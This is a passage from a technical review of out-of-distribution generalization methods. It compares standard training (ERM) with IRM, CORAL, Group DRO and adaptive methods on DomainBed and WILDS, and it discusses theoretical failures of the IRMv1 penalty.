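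The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where ZeroSiam's accuracy on the full test set rose by 23 points even though the source model had misclassified every picture used for adaptation. From the two-class example, one would expect the entropy steps to reinforce those errors. Even Tent, which did badly on average, raised a vision transformer's accuracy on blurred pictures from 28.4% to 42.9% in this test. Lowering the entropy must sometimes improve the shared features even when the guesses are wrong. With 1,000 classes, a step towards the wrong label may still help to separate a picture from most of the other 998 classes, though Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

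## The case for standard training

Most of the gains described so far were reported in the papers that introduced the winning method. Researchers know how to tune their own method well and have less reason to put the same effort into the baseline. Sceptics argue that much of the advantage disappears once ERM gets the same pretrained network, data augmentation and tuning, and that some of the special methods then lower accuracy. They claim only that no other method is reliably better than ERM, not that ERM handles distribution shift well.

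The best-known comparison came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-authored the IRM paper a year earlier. They complained that papers in the field used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing hyperparameters, so nobody could tell whether a gain came from the method or the set-up. Some researchers had not reported how they chose their hyperparameters, so they might have used the test data.

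### DomainBed

Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two consist of MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues, with each camera as a domain. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other kinds of picture, so a model may train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. Each domain serves in turn as the test domain while the model trains on the others.

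On the five datasets without MNIST digits, every algorithm started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used the same augmentation: random crops, mirror images, colour changes and occasional greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on 80% of each domain and used the other 20% to choose among 20 random hyperparameter settings. They ran the study three times, each with new hyperparameter settings, starting weights and data splits. They trained 45,900 networks in total for the nine algorithms in the 2020 preprint.

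*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared standard training (ERM) with invariant risk minimization (IRM) on seven datasets. With models selected on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. Most of that gap came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. On each of the other six datasets, IRM was within 1.3 points of ERM, and on two it was slightly ahead.

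The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at ICLR 2021 covers 14 algorithms, including ARM, and 58,000 models. Two of the other algorithms are Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which gives more weight in training to the domains with the highest loss, and CORAL, which pushes the features of different domains towards the same means and covariances. The table shows test accuracy with its standard error over the three repetitions, again with model selection on the training domains.

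| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | ARM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 85.1 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 64.8 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 45.5 ± 0.3 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
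| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 35.5 ± 0.2 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
| Average of all seven | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 67.5 |

Three repetitions give only a rough standard error, so it makes sense to ignore any difference from ERM smaller than two standard errors of that difference. Of the 25 comparisons in the five dataset rows, eight show differences at least that large. Six are losses: IRM, V-REx, ARM and Group DRO on DomainNet, IRM on PACS, and ARM on Office-Home. The other two are gains for CORAL, on Office-Home and DomainNet. The losses on DomainNet range from 5.4 to 7.6 points, while CORAL's larger gain is 2.2 points.

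DomainNet therefore strongly affects the averages. Without it, IRM, V-REx and ARM would all average within half a point of ERM, though ARM would do so partly because of its result on Colored MNIST. The choice of training method made little difference on most of these datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average and that none of the improvements was statistically significant. The first claim is slightly too strong, because in their own results CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%) when they chose hyperparameters by leaving out one training domain at a time. They recommended ERM, which they called "a safe contender", or CORAL, which had the highest average.

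A tie with ERM is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean only that tuning reduced the method's penalty to almost nothing. Many of these methods become ERM when their penalty weight is zero, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that this is why most of them can match it. By the same reasoning, when a method does much worse than ERM, the tuning is partly at fault, since a setting close to ERM would have avoided the drop in accuracy. But anyone who deploys the method also has to find that setting.

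The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing an 18-layer ResNet with the 50-layer one raised ERM's average on the five datasets in the table by about five points, and data augmentation added a little under one more. CORAL added about one point. The larger network also helps explain why ERM slightly outperformed the published state of the art in their experiments, averaging 81.9% over four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. Some of those competitors had used the smaller network, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some might overtake ERM with a stronger implementation.

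### WILDS

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to choose ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, unlike the shift from photographs to sketches, which few people need a classifier to handle. They kept only datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy. For example, a model trained with ERM detected tumours in tissue images with 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% at a new one. Choosing datasets this way should, if anything, favour the alternatives to ERM.

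Koh and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from a separate shift, such as images from wildlife cameras that appeared in neither training nor test. The table gives test scores, where higher is better, with their standard deviation over at least three runs. The standard deviation is wider than the standard error given in the DomainBed results.

| Dataset: task, by domain | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
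|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species, by camera | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Camelyon17: tumours, by hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells, by experiment | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: effects of molecules, by scaffold | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 17.9 ± 0.5 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
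| GlobalWheat: wheat heads, by place and time | 51.2 ± 1.8 | – | – | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, by group mentioned | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| FMoW: land use from satellites, by year and region | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellites, by country | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
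| Amazon: star ratings, by reviewer | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150: code completion, by repository | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

Most rows show accuracy, but the iWildCam score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. OGB-MolPCBA uses average precision, and PovertyMap uses the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth. For CivilComments, FMoW and PovertyMap, the score is that of the worst-scoring group, and for Amazon it is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

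IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it, CORAL did so on seven of nine, and Group DRO on nine of ten. Some of these differences are within the spread between runs, including all of those on PovertyMap and IRM's six-point deficit on Camelyon17, where ERM's own runs varied widely. Others are far too large to be noise. IRM's F1 on iWildCam was less than half of ERM's, and on RxRx1 it classified 8.2% of the images correctly, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Someone who had chosen IRM for safety on these real tasks would have got much worse results.

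CivilComments is the exception, with all three alternatives about 10 to 14 points ahead of ERM. The task is to recognize toxic comments equally well whichever group they mention, such as Muslims or women. Every group already appears in the training data, so the model only has to improve on a minority of that data, not handle an unfamiliar domain. Group DRO achieves this by giving the minority more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of IRM and CORAL to the same cause, because their code for both methods also sampled the minority more often, so these gains are not evidence for the invariance penalties. Even Group DRO's 70.0% for the worst group is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% over all comments.

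### Adaptation on the same datasets

The sceptics' case is less clear-cut against adaptive methods. In the NeurIPS version of the ARM paper, Zhang and colleagues tested batch-normalization adaptation and ARM-BN on five of the WILDS image datasets. They used the same scores as the previous table and took ERM's results from Koh and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | Batch-normalization adaptation | ARM-BN |
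|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 13.8 ± 0.3 | 23.2 ± 2.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 88.6 ± 1.4 | 87.2 ± 0.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 31.2 ± 0.1 |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 24.6 ± 0.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.17 | 0.49 ± 0.21 |

On Camelyon17, where no method in the previous table beat ERM, normalizing with the test batch raised accuracy by 18.3 points and reduced the spread between runs. The dataset suits this kind of adaptation unusually well. Hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, according to earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite, and half of the test images contain tumour. The average of a large batch therefore reflects the stain more than the mix of classes.

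The same change more than halved the F1 on iWildCam and lowered plain accuracy from 71.6% to 46.4%. Wildlife cameras differ in lighting, background and which animals walk past them. A batch average mixes these differences, so subtracting it can remove information about the animals. ARM-BN recovered most of the accuracy (70.3%), but its F1 was still 7.8 points below ERM's.

Training the model to adapt helped on some of these datasets and hurt on others. On RxRx1, batch-normalization adaptation alone scored ten points below ERM, while ARM-BN scored 1.3 points above it, so training the model to adapt to single experiments added more than eleven points. On FMoW, ARM-BN was 7.7 points less accurate than ERM in the worst region and 11 points less on average (42.0% against 53.0%), while batch-normalization adaptation lost only one or two points. The PovertyMap scores vary too much between runs to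 support a conclusion.

Camelyon17 shows that a method can beat ERM on a real shift. But the same one-line change that raises accuracy on pathology slides lowers it on wildlife photos, and without labels from the new hospital or camera, users can't measure which has happened. Sceptics can therefore accept every number in this table and still recommend ERM as the default.

### A stronger baseline

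DomainBed tuned the ordinary settings of ERM, such as the learning rate, but left the starting weights fixed and capped the length of training. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) also changed the starting weights and the length of training. Its method adds six common techniques but still minimizes the average loss over the training domains, with no additional penalty. With all six, a ResNet-50 averaged 68.9% accuracy on the DomainBed datasets other than the two based on MNIST. The table shows the average when one technique is removed at a time.

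| Technique | What it does | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Uses the average of the network's weights over the course of training | 65.9 |
| Stronger starting weights | Starts from a network pretrained with heavy image augmentation | 67.6 |
| Full data | Finds the training length with a validation set, then retrains on all the data | 67.7 |
| Trainable batch normalization | Updates the normalization statistics during training | 68.3 |
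| Automatic training length | Continues until accuracy on held-out training-domain data stops improving | 68.4 |
| Warm start | Trains the new last layer alone before the rest of the network | 68.7 |

DomainBed sets aside a fifth of each training domain to choose hyperparameters and never trains on it. The full-data step, a second round of training that includes this fifth, raised accuracy on DomainNet from 45.8% to 50.8%, a bigger gain than most of the special methods achieve.

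Plain ERM averages 64.2% in the same comparison, and CORAL 64.5%. The highest score among earlier methods is 68.1%, from combining SWAD, which averages weights during training, with MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, reaches 68.0%. None of these three methods depends on finding features that are invariant across domains. Adding CORAL to SWAD raises the average only from 66.9% to 67.3%.

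The comparison isn't entirely fair to the earlier methods, because ERM++ starts from better weights. With the standard weights, ERM++ averages 67.6%, half a point below MIRO with SWAD. Adding each method to both baselines gives a fairer comparison. DIWA adds 3.8 points to plain ERM but only 0.4 to ERM++, and MIRO adds 1.7 points to ERM and 0.5 to ERM++. Better ordinary training could therefore have provided much of what these methods added to a weak baseline. DIWA also uses about 15 times the training computation of a shortened ERM++ that scored 68.4%.

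Choosing a pretrained network takes some care, because the one that classifies ImageNet best may not lead to the highest accuracy in new domains. Teterwak and colleagues found that one set of ResNet-50 weights with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet led to an average of 62.3% on the DomainBed datasets, while an older set with 76.1% led to 66.6%. The best results came from weights trained for robustness to image corruptions, which scored 79.0% on ImageNet and 68.4% on the new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had guessed that accuracy in new domains depends mainly on the pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy, which these results contradict.

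### Later comparisons with tuned ERM

More recent studies have mostly found the same. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reviews the evidence under the heading "ERM is hard to beat" and cites similar results in federated learning, where many devices or organizations train a model together without pooling their data. It also describes a 2022 study in which methods given extra unlabelled data on ten datasets frequently failed to beat strong ERM baselines. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and the methods that succeeded relied heavily on data augmentation, which is harder to design for text or molecules than for images. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with turning the field's attention to careful evaluation and runs a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input.

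*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) compared ERM with alternative training objectives on data from phone motion sensors rather than photographs. The networks were trained to recognize what people were doing. In one of the paper's two settings, no alternative significantly beat ERM and several did significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM. The networks started from random weights, so ImageNet pretraining can't be the only reason ERM performs well.

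ERM++ came closest to a real improvement. It averaged 0.8 points above ERM in the first setting, a difference that was not statistically significant, and beat it in 52.9% of runs. The results also depended on the network: ERM++ added 2.3 points to one transformer and 2.0 to another model, while most of the losses from alternative objectives occurred on a single type of ResNet. Those objectives would have looked nearly harmless without that ResNet in the study, and much more harmful if it had been the only network tested.

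Another experiment suggests how an invariance penalty can lower accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the weight of a penalty on feature differences between domains, using one split of PACS. As the weight grew, it became harder to tell from the features which domain a picture came from, as intended. But accuracy in the new domain rose only up to a weight of 0.01 and then fell sharply. The paper's explanation is that strong alignment removes features that identify the object along with those that identify the domain. This penalty differs from IRMv1's, and one split is little evidence. Moderate invariance did help in this test, but the benefit depended on a weight that the user has to choose without labels from the new domain.

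### What a failed comparison leaves open

Defenders of these methods reply first that failing to beat ERM under one protocol doesn't show that a method can't beat it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz agree that nobody can rigorously prove a broad negative claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because it specifies no experimental setting. Their preprint ends with some optimism about algorithms that adapt at test time. A benchmark that violates a method's assumption about the domains is also a poor guide to problems where the assumption holds.

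The reply is logically right, but how much it helps a particular method depends on what was wrong with the protocol. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that going beyond 20 draws of the hyperparameters made no significant difference, which is evidence against too little tuning as the fault. Their rules for choosing among the draws are a more serious concern, because IRM does much better on Colored MNIST when the choice is guided by labels from the test domain.

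Another possible fault is too few domains. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six, one of which is always the test domain. This is far fewer than IRM's linear theorem requires, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it is also too few to learn how to adapt. WILDS partly tests this explanation. The training set of iWildCam includes more than 200 cameras, yet IRM did much worse there than on any dataset in DomainBed. OGB-MolPCBA has more than 40,000 training domains, each a molecular scaffold, and IRM again scored far below ERM. Defenders could fairly answer that fewer than four molecules per scaffold, the average across the full dataset, is too few for a penalty that has to be computed in each domain. That answer is harder to give for iWildCam, which averages about 600 pictures per camera across the full dataset.

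Koh and colleagues interpret their own results more hopefully, because neither CORAL nor Group DRO was built for unfamiliar domains. CORAL comes from domain adaptation, and Group DRO suits cases like CivilComments. The researchers expect future methods to make better use of the many domains in WILDS and its extra information, such as the time and place of an image.

Reported gains from some newer methods are small. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) combines a meta-learning method with Fish, an earlier algorithm that rewards updates on which the domains agree. The combination scores 76.6% on Camelyon17, compared with 74.8% for Fish alone and 73.1% for ERM. Its 3.5-point lead over ERM is smaller than the 6.4-point standard deviation that Koh and colleagues found between ERM runs on the same dataset. Batch-normalization adaptation gained about five times as much as this combination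 on Camelyon17.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, keep the aim of IRM but change the tool. Their method adds the same small disturbance $\delta_e$ to every picture in domain $e$, choosing the disturbance that raises the loss most:

$$\min_f \sum_e \max_{\lVert\delta_e\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(x+\delta_e),\,y)\right]$$

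Here $P_e$ is the distribution of domain $e$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Pictures from one domain often share a background, such as grass, while the animals vary. A disturbance common to all the pictures should therefore interfere mostly with the background and teach the network to rely less on the background. Xin and colleagues show that for small disturbances the method amounts to ERM with a gradient penalty, and that IRMv1's penalty is the square of a reweighted version of that gradient penalty.

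They report that their method beats ERM on benchmarks with correlation shift and on others with diversity shift. To isolate the effect of backgrounds, they trained on pictures whose backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class, then tested on pictures with backgrounds from random classes. Their method scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%, a gain of only 0.7 points on a shift the method should suit. The training data formed a single domain, so the test could not show any benefit from comparing domains.

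## Whether the invariance penalty finds the invariant features

IRM's low benchmark scores may be due to datasets that lack useful invariant features, or to a penalty that fails to find the ones they contain. Theorists have examined the second possibility in small artificial problems where they know the right answer in advance. IRMv1 fails on several of these problems, even with unlimited data.

### How many domains the linear case needs

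Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a classification problem with two groups of hidden features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ both follow bell curves whose centres depend on the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

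All domains share $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$, but each has its own $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$. The model receives a mixture of the features, from which it could in principle recover each one. It also has unlimited data from every training domain, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from small samples.

When the mixture and the extractor are linear and there are $d_e$ spurious features, IRM's solution uses only the invariant features if there are more than $d_e$ training domains, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, an extractor that uses spurious features can also satisfy IRM's invariance condition. This extractor has lower training risk than the correct one, so IRM selects it.

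The proof combines unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose a photograph has two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the amount of fencing, each with a standard deviation of 1. Cows average 2 for greenness and 1 for fencing in the first country, and 1 and 2 in the second. Camels average the negatives of these values. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so the same classifier based on the sum is best in both.

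That classifier gets 98.3% of the animals right without using their shape. If shape is a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, shape alone gets 84.1% right. A predictor that combines shape and the sum also passes the test, and gets 99.0% right. In a new country where the averages for cows are −2 and −1, the combined predictor gets about 7% right, while shape alone still gets 84.1%. Training on a third country with averages of 2 and 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 4 there.

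The original linear theorem required 101 domains for 100 inputs and an extractor of rank 10. If 10 of the hidden features are invariant and 90 are spurious, the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 91, which is only slightly fewer and depends on assuming Gaussian features. Their more important contribution is the proof that 90 domains are not enough. They extend this result to V-REx and similar penalties. Photographs and sketches probably differ in more ways than DomainBed has training domains.

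### Invariant only near the training data

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that, in the nonlinear case too, each new domain would remove one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong and construct a predictor to show why.

They draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's examples. Inside the balls, the extractor passes on only the invariant features. Outside them, it passes on everything, and the classifier uses the weights that ERM would have chosen. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

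$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e}{8}\min\left(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\right)\right)$$

where a larger $\epsilon$ means larger balls. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about one example in 270,000. On all the others the predictor matches the correct one exactly. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with $p^2$, so it is almost zero.

If the averages in a new domain are far enough from all the training averages, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. The predictor's error exceeds 97% if the link between the spurious features and the label also reverses strongly enough, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

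The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to divide up the feature space in a peculiar way to imitate it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds that the example depends on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the extractor memorize them. Still, the objective does not discourage the bad solution. Training domains that covered the whole range of possible domains would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM would then do just as well.

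### Where IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does

A different objection applies even to a problem with one spurious feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Shape is therefore the better cue during training, unlike in the original Colored MNIST. The loss is half the squared error.

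As the penalty weight grows, IRMv1 approaches the rule with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)\right] = 0$$

in every training domain $e$. Two numbers describe each rule of interest. The output is $a$ when shape and colour both point to +1, and $b$ when shape points to +1 but colour to −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. If colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, the condition becomes

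$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1)$$

For this to hold at two values of $\beta$, the terms with and without $\beta$ must balance separately. The terms with $\beta$ balance only if $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. Setting $a = b$ gives the null rule $(0, 0)$ and the shape rule $(0.8, 0.8)$. Setting $a + b = 1.25$ gives $(0.956, 0.294)$ and its mirror image. IRMv1 selects $(0.956, 0.294)$ because that solution has the lowest training loss of the four.

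| Rule | $a$, $b$ | Loss, $\beta = 20\%$ | Loss, $\beta = 25\%$ | Loss in test domain, $\beta = 90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938, 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight | 0.956, 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Shape alone (the full version of IRM) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Null rule | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The paper reports a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor it lists gives 0.304. Either way, IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the new domain. Reliance on colour, measured as half the difference between $a$ and $b$, is 0.25 for ERM and 0.33 for IRMv1, so the penalty increases the reliance it is meant to remove.

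This happens because IRMv1, the simplification that made IRM practical, tests only whether multiplying all outputs by one number would help. In the first training domain, when shape and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 and IRMv1's rule outputs 0.956, slightly too high. When only shape points to +1, the average is 0.385 and the rule outputs 0.294, much too low. These two errors cancel exactly in IRMv1's test. The full version of IRM lets the classifier correct each output separately. When only shape points to +1, the best output is 0.385 in the first domain but 0.500 in the second, so the rule fails the full test.

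Adding more training domains would not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each, because IRMv1 would pick the same rule however many were added.

The damage is limited to confidence, because ERM, IRMv1 and the shape rule always predict the same class and so are all 90% accurate in every domain. The problem also doesn't arise in the original Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise, because the extra solutions exist only when the noise is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. In experiments with trained networks and squared error, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task, but the two were about equal on the version with 10% noise. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

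The paper also finds a problem with large penalty weights. In the river example, IRMv1 needed an enormous weight to stop relying on the gauge. But in a finite sample, the correlations in each domain differ slightly from their true values, so only the null rule may satisfy the condition exactly. The paper imitates this by changing the noise rates in three domains by at most half a percentage point. IRMv1 hardly changes at small weights, but at large ones it switches abruptly to the null rule.

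Even the full version of IRM can choose an invariant predictor that is not the best one for the worst domain. In another example, two features each allow an invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses the second predictor, whose loss can rise to 0.50 in other domains, though this is only 0.03 worse than the first.

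The paper also shows that almost any two training domains can be enough for the full version of IRM to identify all the invariant predictors. This holds if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are smooth (strictly, analytic) functions of parameters that vary between domains. The result is compatible with the higher threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so an extractor can't fine-tune a combination such as greenness plus fencing to the training domains.

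### Changing the test: games and MRI

Two repairs address the gap between IRM and IRMv1. IRM games train a separate classifier for each domain and average them, which removes the restriction to linear classifiers. Ahuja and colleagues tested them on four synthetic datasets with the same 25% label noise. In one version, the extractor passes on the raw image, and in the other it is trained along with the classifiers. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

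| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Game, raw image | Game, learned extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored Desprites (simple shapes) | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Fashion MNIST with patches of noise in place of colour | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

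The games give more consistent results than IRMv1, but they are clearly more accurate only on the clothing images. On the simple shapes, no method does noticeably better than random guessing.

Training accuracy also oscillates. On the clothing images, the raw-image version swings between 88%, when it relies heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly uses colour. Ahuja and colleagues explain that the two classifiers keep pulling their average in opposite directions, which is unsurprising because colour is more reliable in one training domain than in the other. With the raw image as input and no limit on the classifier, no single classifier can be the best in both domains. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works if the user already knows that high training accuracy is a sign of relying on the spurious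 feature.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, replace the principle itself. IRM tries to keep the average label for a given prediction the same in every domain. Their method, MRI ("mirror-reflected IRM"), tries to keep the average prediction for a given label the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, makes the same kind of simplification as IRMv1. For squared error, with $o$ for the model's output, the two conditions are

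$$\text{IRMv1: } \mathbb{E}_e[o^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[oy] \text{ for every } e, \qquad \text{MRI-v1: } \mathbb{E}_e[oy] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[oy] \text{ for every } e, e'$$

Huh and Baidya trace IRMv1's failures to the left side of its condition. That side varies between domains, so satisfying the condition in every domain doesn't make anything equal across them. MRI-v1 compares the domains directly. The last two rows of the table show both conditions applied to the two-bit problem and the river example.

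| | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average that the full principle holds fixed | Label, given the prediction | Prediction, given the label |
| Number of conditions for $m$ domains | $m$ | $m - 1$ |
| Solutions in Huh and Baidya's regression with one invariant and one spurious input | Four separate points, two of them not invariant | A line containing every rule that ignores the spurious input |
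| Loss in the test domain of the two-bit problem | 0.382 | 0.180 |
| Choice in the river example | Invariant rule | Null rule |

In the two-bit problem, any weight on colour makes $\mathbb{E}[oy]$ differ between the training domains, so MRI-v1 drops colour. But in the river example, the river's level varies twice as much in one domain as in the other. For a rule with weights $(a, b)$ on the rain and the gauge, $\mathbb{E}[oy] = s(a + 2b)$, where $s$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. This is equal in both domains only if $a = -2b$, which rules out the invariant rule $(1, 0)$. MRI assumes that labels have the same distribution in every domain, so label shift can make it reject the invariant rule.

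Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature in linear problems if the training domains outnumber those features and differ enough. Their proof doesn't assume normal distributions, but it requires as many domains as the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Huh and Baidya also report that MRI-v1 strongly outperformed IRMv1 on nonlinear image problems and came close to the best possible result in new domains. MRI-v1 doesn't rule out the nonlinear construction with the balls, because a predictor that is correct on nearly all the training data nearly satisfies its condition too.

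### When ERM and IRM have the same solution

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ask which kinds of data make the choice between the two methods matter. Under covariate shift, both methods find the best predictor if they have enough data. ERM needs on the order of

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability $1-\delta$. Here $L$ limits the loss on one example and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models. For a large class of models, IRM's formula differs only in having a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, IRM needs about 4% more data.

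ERM and IRM give different results when a spurious feature is an effect of the label, like the gauge in the river, or when a hidden common cause links it to the label. In these cases, ERM keeps using the feature no matter how much data it is trained on. Ahuja and colleagues prove that their version of IRM, which allows a small violation $\epsilon$ of the gradient condition, comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct solution. The data it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ distance takes 16 times as much data.

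The guarantee covers linear models and models in which the label is a polynomial function of the causes. The number of training domains it requires grows as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, so 100 inputs and a quadratic relation require on the order of 10,000 domains. Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected an error in the proof for the linear case and report that the main findings still hold. The theory does not cover nonlinear mixtures of the hidden features, which are typical of photographs.

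Four versions of Colored MNIST test the distinction on neural networks. In each, the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

| Version | Why colour goes with the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Images whose colour matches their label are more likely to enter the dataset | No clear winner |
| Confounded | The noise that flips the label also influences the colour | IRM's error is about 45%, ERM's about 70% |
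| Anti-causal (the original) | The label determines the colour, with some noise | IRM is much better |
| Hybrid | A mixture of the previous two | IRM is much better |

IRM's 45% error in the confounded version is only slightly better than guessing. The covariate-shift version most resembles ordinary image datasets, because a person labelled each digit by its shape and no noise was added afterwards. This may help explain why IRM rarely outperforms other methods on such datasets.

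### How far the Colored MNIST result extends

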